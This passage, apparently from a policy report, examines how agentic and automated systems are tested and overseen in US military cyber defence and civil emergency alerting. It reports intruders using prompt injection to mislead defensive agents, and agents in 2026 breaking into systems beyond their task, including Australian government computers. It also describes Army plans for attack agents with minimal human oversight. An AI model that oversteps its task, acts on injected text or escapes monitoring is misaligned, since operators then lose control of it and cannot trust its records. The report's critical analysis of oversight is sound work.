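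They divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. For DASH, the claim might be that a tool writes workable plans in a crisis, and the evidence would be its 97% score. The argument would have to be that a crisis resembles a two-week experiment with unclassified data and without realistic weather. If that argument is weak, even a genuine score does little to support the claim.

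The usual testing methods depend on eight assumptions, and Richard and colleagues think agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can set bounds on what the system might do | It works out new actions to reach its goal |
| They can specify what information goes in | It chooses its own sources |
| Its connections to other systems stay fixed | It can gain tools and databases after approval |
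| Repeating a test gives a similar result | Small differences grow from one step to the next |
| Old test results still apply | Its memory changes as people use it |
| Its objective stays the same | It may change its priorities as events develop |
| Tests of the parts hold for the whole | Agents pass work to each other, and new errors arise between them |
| A person can supervise it | Its reasoning is hard to follow, and people have less time to step in |

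To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. If an expert takes ten minutes to score each plan, scoring them all takes about 50 hours. Test results for a missile's guidance software remain useful for years because the software stays the same until someone updates it. But if an agent's memory has changed by the following week, testers may have to repeat some or all of the trials, and they can't be sure how many without knowing how much the change affects the agent's performance.

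Richard and colleagues think the published record cannot support a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe for planning. They list four narrower claims that it can support if the methods behind them mature.

Testers might show that an agent is reliable within a bounded mission, such as planning road supply in one province from six named databases. They can judge every step an agent took as well as its final answer, which would expose an agent that reached a good plan without opening the no-strike list. They can have separate software enforce a rule while the agent runs, such as hiding all strike options until the agent has checked that list. They can also measure how much the answers vary. If the same request produces plan A in 70 runs out of 100 and plan B in the other 30, a commander who sees only plan A should be told about the split.

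Some evidence will appear only once people are using the system. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval as a process that continues after fielding. Each approval has an expiry date or condition, and a named owner for the remaining doubts. Approval might lapse after 60 days, for example, or as soon as someone connects a new database. This would slow adoption a little, but it would take much less work than repeating every test after every change.

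Their analysis also has limits. They inferred most of the weaknesses from the properties of agents and ran no experiments, and classified programmes may already do some of what the public documents leave out. They also set aside the eighth assumption, on supervision, because testing it requires studies of people using the system. The Pentagon's assurance about commanders mostly depends on that assumption. A version of the West Point experiment in which officers judged complete plans would be a reasonable way to start testing it.

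The Pentagon was not well placed to adopt continuous testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an earlier GAO review that compared the Pentagon's weapons-testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which test products repeatedly during development and keep collecting user feedback. GAO found that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left out these practices. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

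### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's October report is the closest thing to an outside inspection of how these projects follow the Pentagon's rules. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO asked ten Pentagon components, such as the military services and defence agencies, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition as well as agents.

Three of the ten officials who answered said they did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage such monitoring. Six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the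 tenets.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, so an official who does not yet know about monitoring may find out before the system reaches any troops. It is also partly good news that six officials reported risks, since a team can act on a risk it has identified. The ten were selected cases, so their answers do not show that 30% of all 378 lack a monitoring plan. But the three "don't know" answers are more worrying for any project that uses agents if, as Richard and colleagues argue, some of the evidence can come only from use. A team that has not planned to monitor its agent may then never collect that evidence.

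The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction, though the Pentagon had signalled that it should be followed. A 2022 plan set out 64 tasks for putting the tenets into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The office that leads the work had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the council where the services discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they ran into during that gap.

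It is also unclear who would answer for a bad recommendation. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer sets policy and leads the Agent Network, while the services and agencies are responsible for applying the tenets to their own projects. If the search agent in the earlier example ignored the liaison officer's notes, the commander who approved the strike would be the obvious person to blame, although he would have had the least chance of noticing. The developer who set the agent's search rules and the office that approved it for use would have had more time to find the fault. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what."

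Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the effects of imperfect AI. He may be right about some projects, particularly those where a mistake would do little harm. But the Pentagon would learn which projects those are through monitoring, which need not delay a launch much because most of it happens afterwards. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

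GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a written charter setting out members' duties and a meeting schedule, and deal with the vacant posts. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

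## AI agents defending military and government networks

The Agent Network offers commanders options and leaves the action to them. An agent that defends a computer network can also act, by blocking traffic or disconnecting a machine. The US Army wants such agents to act faster than a person could. The general in charge said in October 2026 that all of this work still had a human in the loop. About two weeks later, the Army named two companies that will help it build software that can respond by itself within set limits.

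### Why defenders want to act without waiting

An intruder who gets into one computer will usually try to reach others from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of compromised machines doubles every five minutes. If nobody intervenes, one machine becomes 64 after half an hour and 4,096 after an hour. Each minute of delay does more harm than the one before, so waiting for a slow check is very damaging.

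However, a fast human check allows little extra damage. If a person approves the response after five minutes, the damage is limited to two machines, compared with one if software acts at once. Cutting the wait from 30 minutes to five saves 62 machines, and removing it altogether saves only one more.

A reviewer may not be free within five minutes when many alerts arrive at once. In April 2026, executives from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies joined an Army exercise about a crisis in the Indo-Pacific (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described the scenario as thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Twenty analysts who need five minutes for each alert can handle 240 an hour. If 2,000 alerts arrive together, the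 last will wait more than eight hours.

Detecting an intrusion can also take longer than approving a response to it. *Active Cyber Defense A Vision for Real Time Cyber Defense* cites a 2013 report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that most initial break-ins took hours, and about a quarter took minutes or seconds, while owners typically needed months to discover them. The figures are old, but they suggest that a defender may gain far more from detecting an intrusion sooner than from skipping approval of the response. Software that only searches for intruders can speed up detection without taking any decision away from a person.

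### From an alarm to a restored machine

An intruder who has stolen a supply clerk's password might use the clerk's account to copy files at 3 a.m. from a server the account has never used. When software detects the copying, the agent investigates by collecting related records, such as which laptop the account used and which other machines that laptop contacted. If the evidence points to an intruder, the agent isolates the laptop by having the network's security software cut its connections.

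Next it patches the flaw that let the intruder move from the laptop to the server. Finally, it restores both machines from backups that predate the break-in, reconnects them and watches for the intruder's return. It patches the flaw before restoring the machines because they would otherwise be open to the same attack. The agent may have to go back a step, for example if the investigation finds a third compromised machine.

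Some of these actions are much easier to reverse than others. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may be lost anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Read more records | Nothing to reverse | Almost nothing |
| Block an outside address for ten minutes | The block expires | Messages delayed in the meantime |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Work that depended on the machine |
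| Patch a flaw | Remove the patch, where possible | Data or programs that the patch damaged |
| Wipe a machine and restore a backup | Often impossible | Newer data and traces of the intruder |

The ranking also depends on what the machine does. Reconnecting a server that dispatches ambulances may take one click, but that does not help a patient who needed an ambulance while the server was offline. An agent therefore needs an accurate record of what each machine is for, and these records can go out of date, as the Minab school's entry did.

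### Army Cyber Command's agents

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture, Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), published through the Army Research Laboratory, set out a design for handing this cycle to autonomous software agents. US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's part of the Pentagon's network and attacks enemy networks, began building its current agents in April 2026, when it set up Task Force Lexington.

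The task force had eight to ten members when Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, revealed its existence in August. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) reports that the task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitated human workflows, and that the command already had 17 agent-based elements searching the network daily. Eubank said the command had avoided the largest commercial models, partly because of their cost.

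By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. Such teams are normally made up of people who look for intruders and help remove them. The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before the command gradually lets them work on the real network, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

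Eubank told a conference on 12 October that "all work right now" was safeguarded with a human in the loop. But he also said that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily check would review actions the agents had already taken rather than approve each one in advance. A board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

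This may not matter much for an agent that only reads records, and the command may require separate approval for more serious actions. In his statement, he did not specify which actions, if any, need that approval.

Eubank compares the agents to new human operators, who are allowed to do little at first and gain more freedom as they learn. He wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Starting with narrow permissions is sensible, but the comparison is imperfect because ten copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, whereas ten people trained by the command are likely to make different ones. A good record on familiar intrusions is also a less reliable guide to how an agent will handle an unfamiliar one than it would be for an experienced analyst, who might at least recognise that something is odd and ask for help.

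The period of close supervision could produce useful evidence. If the command records every action an agent proposes and what the human decided, it can see how often the two disagree and which was right. It could also plant errors, as suggested for target lists, to see whether supervisors catch them.

### Project Griffin and the decision to act

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to move from detecting threats to responding to them automatically. According to Pugh, quoted in MeriTalk (2026), the first awards cover an "autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator", or a response made together with the operator. Letting the agent respond alone within those limits would be a form of pre-authorisation.

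The Army published its request in August and received 108 submissions in about a week, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. It narrowed the field to ten companies and then two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army named the two in late October as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total, which is very little for the Pentagon, and it has yet to produce public results.

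DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes an Army request for agents with seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching. For oversight, administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response. The system also needs a complete record of its actions, a way to undo its commands and a master kill switch that stops pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds.

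A kill switch can only stop an action that has not finished. If the agent isolates a server in one second, a person watching the screen will probably see it afterwards and will need the undo function, which reverses the command but not the disruption it caused. The thresholds matter more because they determine what the agent does before anyone can step in.

A simple calculation gives the threshold for acting on an alarm without waiting for a person. Let p be the probability that the alarm is genuine, L the damage prevented by acting now instead of waiting, and F the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if p·L > (1−p)·F, which means p must exceed F ÷ (F + L).

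Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting would do 20 units of damage if an attack is real. If a mistaken ten-minute block does 1 unit of harm, the agent should impose one when it is more than about 5% sure that the attack is real. If wrongly isolating a laptop does 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%. For a hospital's records server, where a mistake might do 200 units, the threshold is about 91%.

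L covers only the damage done during the wait. If an analyst can answer in two minutes, L is small and the agent should need more confidence before acting alone. If thousands of attacks have overwhelmed the analysts, L is large and the threshold falls. This gives some support to Pugh's suggestion, reported in Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, that the Army might accept more autonomy in wartime than in peacetime. But a wartime enemy would also try harder to deceive the agent, so the agent's stated confidence would be less reliable at the same time as commanders were lowering the threshold.

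The agent's confidence ratings also have to match how often its alarms are genuine. If only 60 of every 100 alarms that it rates at 90% are genuine, a 90% threshold offers much less protection than the administrator thinks.

### What the speed figures measure

Eubank said an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That is about 60 times faster, counting six months as 125 working days. But this is a single comparison, and it does not show whether the officer worked on the task full time or how much checking the agent's result needed.

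Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That nearly sevenfold gain would be very valuable if the 15 hours include review. Both figures measure the time to complete a piece of work, not how quickly the Army stops an intruder.

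Pugh said Panoptic Junction, the U.S. Army's AI monitoring platform, had a success rate of roughly 90% in detecting malicious activity. The Army's *Forging the Future* reports 87% for a prototype that directs monitoring tools, which may be an earlier version of Panoptic Junction. Both figures come from the Army, and detection rates don't account for false alarms.

Even rare false alarms can outnumber real ones. On a network with a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, a tool that detects 90% of malicious events will find 90. If it also wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms will be genuine. Under the thresholds above, an 8% likelihood is enough to justify a ten-minute block but not isolating a laptop. The agent would first have to investigate and rule out most of the false alarms, so the quality of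 its investigation matters at least as much as its speed.

Public trials provide less evidence. According to DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, a 2024 test it ran with Army Cyber Command showed that a platform for threat-detection tools could run in an operational test environment. That is much easier than outperforming analysts. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, came closer to measuring how well AI can repair flaws. Competitors built software that found and patched flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they could check what the software missed and whether its patches worked.

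A competitor lost points for a bad patch, but a bad patch on a working network might stop a hospital from admitting patients. A fair trial of Griffin would therefore count the services it wrongly interrupted as well as the intruders it stopped. The Army plans to automate "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders test a network together, and it could collect both counts during those exercises.

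### How a defensive agent can do harm

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, its five areas of risk are privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The guidance advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which Autokaam's informal commentary, *five eyes spook shops warn agentic ai too wonky*, paraphrases as piloting "the boring, reversible tasks first".

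The most obvious danger when an AI agent defends a network is a false alarm about a vital service. The agent might mistake a large overnight backup for data theft and isolate the server, disrupting the service as an attacker might want to. If several agents work together, the mistake can also spread, because the agent that isolates machines may accept the detection agent's conclusion without checking it.

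An attacker can deliberately cause such a mistake. Intruders control some of what a defensive agent reads, including emails and file names, so they may be able to use prompt injection or make a healthy server look compromised. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that Felipe Fernandez, a technology chief at the security company Fortinet Federal, told a conference in October that "you can't expect the model to protect itself". He recommended controls outside the agent that can block its access whatever it concludes.

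Excessive permissions make all these errors worse. An agent that can disconnect every machine on a network is an attractive target, and Wayne Sok, an Army official, warned that vulnerable agents would leave the network more exposed than before. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he would not want to give an agent the same access rights he has. An agent that reads records should not be able to wipe a server, and an agent that isolates laptops does not need access to the hospital's systems.

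Officials at the same conference disagreed about whether a human must always be involved. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop, while Rojas doubted that agencies had the staff to keep a person involved at every step. Each position is reasonable for some actions. Requiring approval for every ten-minute block would take up analysts' time for little benefit, but a request to wipe a server is rare and serious enough to justify interrupting someone.

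Agents can also act outside their assigned task. In 2026, agents that nobody had told to attack anything broke into real systems, including Australian government computers, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Australia's Medicare portal was accessed in June, but the access was only discovered in August, and the government was told in September. A kill switch would not have helped in July because nobody had yet noticed the access.

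Eubank said in October that none of his command's agents had strayed. That is encouraging, but the claim is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. Independent records of the agents' actions, kept where the agents cannot alter them, would make it easier to believe.

Those records would also help settle who was responsible for an error. Eubank said in August that humans were "all responsible for risk" and that no agent could assume risk. Under Griffin, the agent might wrongly shut down a service while staying within its limits, and the operator on duty might learn of it only afterwards. The person who set the threshold would then have influenced the outcome more than the operator did, so the record should include who set it and why.

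### Plans to attack with agents

Army Cyber Command also wants agents that can attack. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, an Intercept investigation published on 19 October, Biddle (2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE that the command circulated to possible contractors. ECHOTRIBBLE is a programme for agents that would find and "neutralize" targets on an adversary's systems. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to the project's web page, as reported by Help Net Security.

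Eubank's statement about a human in the loop covered the command's work at the time, so it does not contradict plans for a future tool. But the plans suggest that the command thinks it can eventually do without close oversight, at least for some missions.

The military has a reason to limit contact with such an agent, because messages to and from its operators could expose it. Pugh also argues that the Army cannot hold back while its adversaries use the same technology. That is a strong argument for faster defence but a weaker one for attacking with little supervision, because an enemy's use of AI does not make the Army's own agents better at recognising the right target.

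The safeguards planned for Griffin would be hard to apply here, because the Army can keep a list of what each machine does and reverse a mistaken command only on its own network. Experts told The Intercept that an agent might pass through civilian networks, such as those of a water utility or a small business, on the way to its target. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, called autonomous systems with a mandate to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous", and pointed out that AI systems had already attacked unintended targets. He founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the year's break-ins support his point about unintended targets.

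According to Stanciuc (2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*), the Army has picked a bid for the programme. It is not publicly known whether a working tool exists, and the command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

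## Earthquake alerts and wildfire detection: fast automation in civil emergencies

Civil emergency services face the same trade-off between speed and checking as the Army's network defenders, though usually without an enemy. On the US west coast, automated systems use earthquake sensors to send phone warnings and slow down trains without human approval. In California, AI spots smoke in wildfire camera images, but a person checks the image before crews set out. Even a short check would do far more harm to earthquake warnings, which are useful only for seconds, than to wildfire response, because fire crews need many minutes just to arrive.

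### From the first wave to the phone

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington, is conventional automation, not an AI agent. It applies formulas and thresholds that seismologists chose beforehand.

An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak P-wave and a slower S-wave that does more of the damage. Seismometers near the epicentre record the P-wave and send their readings to processing centres. Software there checks whether readings from several stations agree, estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and calculates how strongly the ground will shake in each area. If the result passes a threshold, the system issues an alert, which partners deliver through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems.

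The warning time depends on distance from the epicentre. Suppose the P-wave travels at 6 km a second and the S-wave at 3.5, and the nearest few stations are 18 km from the epicentre. The P-wave reaches them after 3 seconds. If processing takes another 3 seconds and delivery 4, phones sound 10 seconds after the earthquake starts. The S-wave takes 30 seconds to reach a town 105 km away, so people there get 20 seconds to move away from windows and get under a table. Within 35 km of the epicentre, where the shaking is usually worst, the S-wave arrives before the warning.

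A human check would extend the radius of that area by 3.5 km for every second it took. If a duty seismologist needed 15 seconds to look at the readings, the town would get 5 seconds of warning instead of 20, and nobody within about 88 km would get any.

Trains can use a few seconds of warning better than most people can. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, has connected its train controls to earthquake warnings since 2012. An alert automatically slows its trains to 26 mph (42 km/h), so a false alert causes only a short delay. A train travelling at 108 km/h and braking at one metre per second squared would take about 18 seconds to slow to 42 km/h, and would then have about 15% of its original kinetic energy. After only 5 seconds of braking, it would still be travelling at 90 km/h, with 69% of its original kinetic energy.

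### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. Phones buzzed in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, according to *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that this was probably the first time the agency had reported a non-existent earthquake. Earlier errors had exaggerated the magnitude or depth of real ones, according to the version of the report in Aletihad.

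USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) confirms the error and gives a preliminary explanation. The software had misread data from five seismometers. Readings from three were false because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth instrument had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. ShakeAlert had safeguards against such signals, but they were insufficient.

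Agreement between stations replaces much of the checking that a human reviewer would do elsewhere, but it is a strong check only if the stations fail independently. Suppose each station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false reading at any moment. Five independent stations would all give false readings at the same moment once in a thousand trillion times. If three of them share a link that fails one time in a thousand and makes all three readings false, this would happen once in a billion times, which is a million times as often. These probabilities are invented, but they show why it was a mistake to count the five stations as independent.

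ShakeAlert might avoid some false alerts by waiting longer before alerting distant users. At the speeds above, the S-wave from a real earthquake would have taken about 83 seconds to travel 180 miles. The system could in principle have waited another 15 seconds before alerting people that far away, and used the time to check whether stations more than 100 km from the supposed epicentre had detected anything. Distant users would still have had nearly a minute's warning, but the same delay would be too long for people near the epicentre.

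Correcting the alert took much longer than sending it. USGS had deleted the report by 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025), while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts the cancellation roughly an hour after the alert. The two articles may refer to different steps. California lawmakers demanded an explanation within days (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*), and USGS published its account on 13 January, 40 days after the error. No operator had approved the alert, so there was no individual to blame for acting in haste, and the account deals with equipment and software. The Pentagon, by comparison, had apparently not released its Minab report after nine months.

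A human approval step does not rule out false alerts either. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

ShakeAlert can also fail to warn people who expected a warning. In July 2019 it detected two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, but Los Angeles residents with the city's alert app received no alert because the shaking forecast for the city was below the app's threshold. Many complained, and the city lowered the threshold. A lower threshold means more alerts for shaking that people barely notice, and some people may start ignoring the alerts.

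### A camera, a red box and a dispatcher

ALERTCalifornia, a programme at the University of California San Diego, runs a network of more than 1,000 cameras on high ground across California. In 2023 it and Cal Fire, the state's fire service, added software trained on recorded footage to tell smoke from other airborne particles. By September all 21 of Cal Fire's dispatch centres had the software, according to the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*.

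When the software detects an anomaly, it draws a red box around it on a screen for officials to check (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The text message that woke one battalion chief just before 3 a.m. in August 2023 read that an anomaly "has been confirmed" (California Governor's Office, *ICYMI*, 2023), so someone had already looked at the image. The cameras cannot dispatch engines or aircraft themselves, which makes this a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

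This divides the work more sensibly than Patriot did. Dispatch staff once had to watch camera feeds constantly, but now software watches them and people judge the few images it flags.

The cameras often detect fires before anyone calls 911. In one year, according to Cal Fire figures published by Government Technology, the service recorded 7,553 wildfires. The cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before a 911 call. Those 636 were 38% of the fires the cameras detected but only 8% of all fires. Early in the programme, CBS News reported that AI had found 40% of "fires" before a call, which may well have meant 40% of the ones it detected. For 2025, a Cal Fire official quoted by SecurityInfoWatch said the system had alerted the service to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before any call. If Cal Fire counted both years in the same way, the number of fires it first learned of from a camera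 roughly tripled.

These counts do not show how much time the cameras saved, because a fire the software spots one minute before a call counts the same as one it spots an hour before. Microsoft says the system has detected a fire up to 2.5 hours before the first call, but this is the company's own account of the best case. The gain is probably largest at night, when few people are awake to see smoke. Gulf News' *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires* describes a fire that a camera spotted at 3 a.m. in a remote forest east of San Diego. The captain it alerted called in about 60 firefighters.

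### What the check costs

Mist and dust can look like smoke. The fire counts leave out these false alarms, so they cannot be used to calculate how often the software is wrong. Even a low error rate could produce many false alarms, because the system processes more than 7 million images a day, according to Microsoft. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, it would raise about 70 false alarms a day, compared with about ten real fires a day (3,600 a year).

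Suppose Cal Fire sent two engines to each of those 70 false alarms for an hour. That would waste 140 engine-hours a day, and some of those engines would be unavailable when a real fire started. If a dispatcher needed two minutes to check each alarm, checking all 80 would take 160 minutes a day, or less than eight minutes for each of the 21 centres.

The dispatcher's two-minute check also gives a real fire time to grow. If a fire spreads outwards in a circle at 5 metres a minute, a crew that responds to a phone call and arrives 30 minutes after ignition would find about 7.1 hectares burning. If a camera detects the fire ten minutes before the call and the crew leaves at once, it finds 3.1 hectares. With a two-minute check, it finds 3.8. The check reduces the area saved by about a sixth, which seems acceptable for keeping engines available. In extreme wind the reduction would be greater, and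 a centre could limit it by having the crew board the engine while the dispatcher looks at the picture.

Dispatchers can also check an alert well because they see the smoke themselves, can often compare another camera's view, and soon learn whether there was a fire. An officer reviewing a name from Lavender had none of these advantages. People can also use their corrections to train the software to recognise images that show only dust. But dispatchers review only what the software flags, so a fire it misses goes unreported until someone phones.

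### When power, phones or sensors fail

An earthquake alert usually goes out before strong shaking has damaged the networks that carry it to more distant users. Alerts for aftershocks are harder to deliver, because by then power may be out and phone masts down. Congestion affects Wireless Emergency Alerts much less than ordinary calls, because a mast broadcasts each alert to every phone in range at once, but the alerts still can't reach a phone without signal.

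Losing seismometers delays alerts. If the nearest working stations are 36 km from the epicentre instead of 18 km, the P-wave takes 3 seconds longer to reach them, and the radius of the area without warning grows from 35 km to about 45 km. The Nevada failure was of a kind that is harder to handle, because the broken link delivered false readings instead of no data. Stricter rules for rejecting odd signals would prevent some false alerts but might also delay or suppress a real one.

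Wildfires can burn the power lines and communication links that cameras need, and heavy smoke can hide a new fire behind an old one. Overlapping cameras help, but it is harder for the software to locate a fire that only one camera can see. Calls from the public are still the best backup. In the year with 7,553 wildfires, the cameras missed 5,885 (78%), so a fire service that cut its call-takers because it had cameras would be making a serious mistake.

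To fake an earthquake, a saboteur would have to mislead several stations at once or break into a link or processing centre they share. USGS attributes the Nevada alert to malfunctions, not an attack, but the incident shows that a shared link deserves as much protection as the instruments. Someone could fake a wildfire with a smoke source or old footage to draw crews away, though a dispatcher with a second camera has a reasonable chance of noticing. An attack that made the software overlook real smoke would be more dangerous, because no red box would appear for anyone to check.

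### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

The previous section's threshold for acting without waiting, F ÷ (F + L), applies here too. Suppose slowing a train when there is no earthquake does 1 unit of harm (F), and slowing it before a real one prevents 100 units (L). The system should brake whenever the probability of an earthquake is above about 1%. If an agency is deciding whether to stop someone's disability payments, waiting a week to check might do 1 unit of harm, while a wrongful stop might do 50, because the person could miss the rent. The agency would need to be about 98% sure that the payments should stop before acting without a check.

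Repaying a wrongly refused benefit later doesn't fully reverse the harm if the person has meanwhile lost a home. A mistaken arrest is even harder to reverse, because the time spent in a cell can't be returned. When a false earthquake alert slows a train, passengers lose little more than a few minutes, and everyone soon learns that the alert was false. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit may never find out unless the applicant appeals, and the people with most to lose may be the least able to appeal.

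Even a brief, reversible action does harm when it affects enough people. If a false alert reaches 500,000 phones and each owner loses two minutes, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total. Some drivers may also brake dangerously. Agencies that let automated systems act first therefore have reason to measure false alerts and publish their causes, as USGS did.

### The budget office's rules for civilian agencies

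The main US rule on this is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or public safety. It presumes that many uses qualify, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits. Human involvement alone does not exempt a use from the category.

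For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment and have an independent colleague review it, monitor results and train operators. They must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They must also ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability", along with a fail-safe where practicable. According to a footnote, an AI safety mechanism may have to act immediately, which would make it impracticable to require a person to approve its activation. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

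That footnote would suit automatic train braking very well, but it is based on urgency and does not mention reversibility, which matters just as much. An agency could argue that locking someone out of a benefits account is an urgent measure against fraud, even though the account holder may suffer the consequences for weeks.

The memorandum excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, which probably leaves out most or all of ShakeAlert. The wildfire software counts as AI, but Cal Fire is a state agency and the memorandum binds federal ones. The memorandum also leaves AI in national security systems to other policies.

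An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Limited pilots that the officer approves are exempt.

Agencies can also decide that a use they presumed to be high-impact is not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a compilation of the government's 2025 list, counts 110 such cases, alongside 445 high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found mixed compliance with the safeguards, which were due by 3 April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, while the State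 Department's two remaining ones had no information about an appeal process.

Much depends on what "principal basis" means. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, gave a useful answer, reported in MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. If an official independently examines an applicant's record and bases the decision on it, an AI summary is generally not the principal basis. If the official approves the AI's output without examining the record, that output is the principal basis and the safeguards apply. This is a much better test than asking whether a human approved the decision, and a 20-second check like those described for Lavender would presumably fail it. Its weakness is that the agency assesses its own reviewers and has an incentive to find them careful, because that saves it a good deal of work.

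The Department of Homeland Security still forbids relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. But in September 2026 it let its chief AI officer grant exceptions even for prohibited uses, if they are consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. An exception for arrests would remove the human check where mistakes are hardest to undo, while one for a translation tool would do little harm.

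Agencies may also lack the staff for human review. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an Agriculture Department IT official described human involvement as "untenable". Sorting actions by reversibility would at least show a short-staffed agency where to assign its remaining reviewers.

President Trump signed two executive orders on AI on 29 September 2026, and neither appears to have changed the oversight duty. One directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, it leaves earlier documents unchanged and for now gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. The order also calls for a proposed new statutory definition within 60 days, which could eventually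 affect which systems the rules cover. The other order established America.gov, a single website for federal services.

### Agents on the phone line and the web portal

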